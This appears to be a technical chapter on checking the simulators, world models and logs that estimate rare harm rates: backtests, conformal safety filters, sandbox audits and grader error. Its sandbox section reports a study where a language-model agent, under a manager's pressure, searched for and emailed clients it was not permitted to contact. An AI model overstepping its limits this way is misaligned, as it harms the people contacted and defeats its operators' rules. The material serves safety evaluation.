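Real tests of a new policy are usually too few to reveal a rare harm, so the evaluator also has to check the simulator, model or log behind the estimate. It makes sense to start with checks that need only existing records, and to do new runs once the source has passed those.

### Backtesting on the old policy

In a backtest, the evaluator uses the source to predict the old policy's harm rate and compares the prediction with the log. Williams and colleagues ran a kind of backtest when they had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations. A clear mismatch is a reason to stop, because faults in the source, such as a wrong frequency of dangerous scenes, usually affect its estimates for both the old policy and the new one.

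Passing this check is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, partly because the log contains so few harms. The warehouse log has 4 injuries, which is compatible at the 95% level with any expected number from about 1.1 to 10.2. Two simulators whose injury rates differ by a factor of nine could therefore both pass.

A backtest can also miss a fault in the model because of how the old policy behaved. The warehouse model that leaves out the person predicts the old policy's injury rate exactly, but its estimate for the new policy is 20 times too low. Splitting the backtest by situation would expose the fault. If the model were right, only about one log in 10 million would have 4 injuries in encounters where the model predicts 0.04. But the evaluator has to think of that split, and no split can test an action that the old policy never took.

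### Held-out failures

The next check uses actual failed runs that the developers kept out of the model's training data. The evaluator counts how many of these failures the model predicts and how often it wrongly predicts failure for successful runs.

Small tests leave a model's error rates uncertain. If a model recognises all 30 held-out failures in a test, it could still miss up to 10% of such failures, by the rule of three. Checking the false-alarm rate takes far more data. To estimate a harm rate of 0.001, an evaluator might want a false-alarm rate below 0.0001, and showing that takes about 30,000 safe runs with no false alarms.

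This test is needed even when the video looks clean. In one MiraBench example, Yang, Shen and colleagues gave a video model an instruction that described a robot failing to lift a milk carton. The model generated a successful lift with no visible flaw.

A model's scores can also change a lot when actions are altered, yet not separate failures from successes well. Xu and colleagues tested this in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, using 111 successful and 114 failed attempts to move drawers and doors. A version of their model trained further on altered grasps showed the largest difference in scores between original and altered actions (0.067), but its AUROC on the real outcomes was only 0.67. Another version, also trained on altered drawer and door movements, had a smaller difference (0.030) but a higher AUROC (0.84). Nobody had executed the altered actions used to measure the score difference,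 so some of them might have succeeded.

The same network controlled the robot in these tests. After the training on grasps, the robot opened the drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. An evaluator who repairs such a model therefore also changes the policy and has to evaluate it again.

Testing a model on held-out failures mostly shows whether it recognises kinds of failure that someone has already seen, so a model that recognises every dropped cup may still miss the first crushed one.

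### Altered actions from the same start

To test predictions about new behaviour more directly, the evaluator can restart from one situation, change a single action, and compare the real effect with the predicted one. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure the error as

$$\frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

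where $\Delta$ is the real change in outcome and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted change. An exact prediction scores 0, and a model that ignores the action scores 1. Near a person, swerving instead of driving on raises the warehouse robot's injury probability by 0.2, but the model that leaves out the person predicts a rise of 0.002. Its error is 0.99.

Gaggar and colleagues retrained the part of a published world model that predicts what follows an action, using different datasets of 100,000 interactions. One version was trained only on successful demonstrations, and another on demonstrations with random noise in the actions. The two had similar prediction errors on 50 fixed runs, so they would have scored about equally in a backtest. But when one action changed, the version trained with noise predicted the effect about 16% more accurately in a cube-pushing task and about 48% more accurately in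 a peg-insertion task.

The test requires restarting from exactly the same situation, so Gaggar and colleagues could run it only in simulation. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a world model for robots, proposes a version for real hardware that uses matched or carefully reset starts. Evaluators would compare contacts, successes and the ranking of alternative actions. Small differences between the starts would add noise.

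The size of the change matters too. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports that driving models respond to a changed path but become less accurate as the path departs from the training data. The evaluator should therefore include changes as large as the actual differences between the old and new policies.

### How closely the reference repeats itself

Two sets of real runs differ by chance, so the evaluator needs to know by how much before attributing a mismatch to the model. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues scored their repeated simulator runs as though they came from a world model, the error in the stage of failure was 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 2. The seven world models had errors of 0.633 to 0.817, far more than chance would explain.

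When harm is rare, chance explains much more of the difference between a model's prediction and a log. Logs of 100,000 runs of the old warehouse policy would average 4 injuries, and two such logs would typically differ by about 3. A model that predicts 7 injuries is therefore no further off than a second log would typically be.

Repeating the reference runs can't detect errors in the reference itself, such as a trusted simulator that leaves people out.

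### Disagreement among models

Disagreement among models trained on the same data can stay low when an imagined run drifts towards familiar situations. Berger and colleagues found that it also stayed low in runs that started in familiar situations, even as the error in a robot's body position grew over 50 imagined steps.

Each of the five models in the ensemble starts from the *imagined* situation, even if the real robot would not have reached it. Suppose all five predict that a robot advances 1 metre per step, but on a wet floor it advances 1.02 metres. The models would agree at every step, yet after 50 steps the imagined robot would be a metre away from the real one.

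### A threshold for unfamiliar predictions

Using disagreement as an alarm requires a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold using trajectories that the developers kept out of training. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this method to a *safety filter*, which overrides a robot's planned action if a learned model predicts danger or if the prediction is too unfamiliar.

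They give each held-out trajectory a score, which is the level of uncertainty that at most a fraction $b$ of its steps exceed. They then sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

$$\lceil (1-a)(N+1) \rceil$$

as the threshold. With 99 trajectories and $a = 0.05$, this is the 95th score. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the held-out ones, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than a fraction $b$ of its steps will exceed the threshold.

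This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it sets no minimum for how many dangerous predictions the alarm catches. Even an infinitely high threshold would satisfy it. In a test with a simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the danger zone. The filter recognised 95% of unsafe situations with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher, which would still satisfy the guarantee.

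In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and in 20% with the calibrated alarm, about half the rate without a filter. Runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%.

The safest way to estimate a harm rate is to treat the outcome of every flagged rollout as unknown. Suppose the alarm flags 3% of rollouts and 0.1% of the others end in harm. Even if every unflagged prediction is correct, the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 0.097% to about 3.1%. Discarding the flagged rollouts would give 0.1%, but this assumes that they are no more dangerous than the rest.

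False alarms alone can make this range too wide for rare harm. The smallest usable value of $a$ is $1/(N+1)$, so guaranteeing that at most 0.1% of familiar trajectories trigger false alarms takes at least 999 calibration trajectories.

### Adjusting to observed errors

An ensemble's members can agree on a prediction that is wrong from the first step. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed, but the difference between the predicted and observed situations rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

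Their safety filter uses that difference. At each step, it evaluates the situations within a certain distance of the model's prediction and acts on the most dangerous one. The distance depends on an error allowance $\alpha_t$, which changes after every observation:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the observed situation fell outside the distance and 0 if it fell inside. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.04, which widens the distance, and a hit raises the allowance by 0.01, which narrows the distance. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. A limit set by conformal calibration stops the distance from growing indefinitely.

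Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded attempts. When the camera images were delayed, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the filter by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy had fewer failures but often left the arm stalled.

For a 100-step run with the simulation settings, the guarantee gives at least a 95% chance that the observed situation falls outside the distance in no more than 47% of steps. The 47% is the sum of the 20% target, a 10% calibration tolerance and 17% for the time the method needs to adapt. The guarantee does not limit the harm rate, and it assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes.

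This correction can't be used inside an imagined run, because there is nothing real to compare with. An evaluator can still record the same prediction errors during reference runs, and end imagined rollouts before the point where those errors usually become large enough to change a safe outcome into a harmful one or the reverse.

### Auditing the sandbox

A faulty test environment can make an agent look safe. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong investment firm where a language-model agent emailed quarterly updates to clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. Only existing clients of a certain class who had consented to marketing were eligible. During pilot runs, the sandbox had four faults that produced no error messages:

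- A search in an unrecognised format returned no results, so the agent had no reason to think that anyone matched.
- A search with a misspelled field name returned the whole database instead of a filtered list.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't detect its own mistakes.
- A search that was too broad returned only the 50 most compliant records, so the agent could never reach ineligible people.

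The second fault could create violations, and the fourth hid them. Voroshilov found the fourth by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. He threw out 51 pilot runs because of such problems. In the repaired sandbox, an agent whose instructions didn't state who was eligible emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs.

The analysis also had faults. A summary table left out one type of violation, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. The code also counted blocked emails as sent, and this reversed the result of an experiment that tested which controls worked. Voroshilov now runs a script of 15 checks before collecting any data.

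An evaluator can catch many such faults by running an agent scripted to cause harm and checking that the harm appears in the final table. In the warehouse simulator, a robot scripted to swerve at every person should injure someone in 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of runs. This check should come before the resource-intensive tests because a fault can invalidate all of them.

The evaluator also has to decide whether near misses count. Under sustained pressure, agents with clear instructions searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs but emailed any in only 4. Counting only sent emails is right for estimating the rate of completed harm, but it leaves out the 11 near misses.

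### Grader errors when harm is rare

Suppose 0.1% of runs are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of harmful runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of runs it flags is

$$0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0109$$

About 8% of the flagged runs (0.0009/0.0109) are harmful. An evaluator who reports the flagged share of runs as the harm rate overstates the rate by a factor of 11. False alarms also hide differences between policies. This grader would flag 1.00% of the old warehouse policy's runs and 1.09% of the new one's, although the new policy causes 25 times as many injuries.

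If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, there is a simple correction. With $g$ for the flagged share, $s$ for the share of harmful runs that the grader catches and $f$ for its false-alarm rate,

$$\hat p = \frac{g - f}{s - f}$$

But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate $f$. If the evaluator uses 1% when the true rate is 1.1%, the estimate is 0.0021, twice the true value. If the true rate is 0.9%, the estimate is negative.

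Having people review every flagged run is usually better. For 100,000 runs, that means about 1,090 reviews, of which 90 find real harm. The reviewers would still miss 10 harmful runs among the roughly 98,900 that the grader passed, and a random check of 1,000 of those has about a 10% chance of including one. The evaluator can measure the miss rate with less work by testing the grader on staged or previously confirmed failures.

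Reviewers make mistakes too. In WorldFailBench, two experts gave the same failure labels 92% of the time, and people confirmed 97% of a sample of outcomes on which two AI graders had agreed. An error rate of 3% matters little when half of all runs fail, but it could obscure a harm rate of 0.1%.

### The smallest rate a test can detect

If a test finds no harm of a certain kind, the evaluator should report how common that harm could be and still escape notice. Before examining GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues fixed a formula for this. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that occurred at least $m = 10$ times in the sample. They also allowed for up to $M = 10$ new kinds, and accepted a total risk of $\alpha = 5\%$ of missing one above the threshold. The threshold is the smallest rate $\theta$ for which

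$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} \le \frac{\alpha}{M}$$

The left side is the probability of fewer than ten occurrences in $N$ conversations. With $N$ of about 700,000, the threshold is 0.00286%, or roughly one in 35,000.

At that rate, the sample would contain 20 occurrences on average, so the threshold is about $20/N$. The rule of three gives $3/N$ because it requires only one occurrence of one kind of harm. Requiring ten occurrences raises the 3 to 15.7, and allowing for ten kinds of harm raises it to 20. A test of 10,000 warehouse runs with both requirements would have a threshold of about 0.2%, twice the new policy's true injury rate.

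The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, but a kind with a rate just below the threshold could still appear about 28,000 times in a billion replies. The calculation assumes that the audit finds every kind that occurs ten times. Missed occurrences raise the threshold, as they raise the bound in the rule of three.

### What to report

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting how a system will behave from justifying a claim that it is safe. The latter requires explicit assumptions, uncertainties and operating limits, so a harm rate alone is not enough. A record for the new warehouse policy might look like this, with some invented details:

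| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and unit | Injury to a person, per run |
| Source | 100,000 recorded runs of the old policy, reweighted |
| Policy difference | Swerves near a person in 50% of encounters, up from 2%; largest weight 25 |
| Effective sample size | About 89,000 for all runs, but 4 for injuries |
| Coverage gaps | Only 20 swerves near a person; no reversing near people |
| Environment error | No simulator involved; log from one warehouse, day shifts only |
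| Grader error | Found all 30 staged injuries, so could miss up to 10%; people reviewed every flagged run |
| Smallest detectable rate | 0.003% under the old policy, for one kind of injury to appear at least once |
| Forecast | 0.001 per run, 95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0026; scoring due after 20,000 runs |

The interval covers only sampling error in the number of recorded injuries. For a simulator or learned model, the entry on environment error would instead list the backtest result, the errors on altered actions and the share of rollouts that the uncertainty alarm flagged.

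The forecast needs a date, a grader and a scoring rule that nobody can change after seeing the outcome. It also shouldn't be zero, because a logarithmic score penalises a zero forecast infinitely if the harm occurs. Williams and colleagues avoid this by converting $K$ harms in $N$ runs into a forecast of $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, which is about 0.00005 for no harms in 10,000 runs.

The record should keep every version of the forecast and any later corrections. After looking at the GPT-5.4 outcomes, Williams and colleagues found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and that a programming error had weakened the forecasts based on hard prompts. Both mistakes had favoured their simulation. Correcting them raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over the hard-prompt forecasts from 0.006 to 0.047, and the p-value for its advantage over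 reusing the old rates from 0.20 to 0.66.
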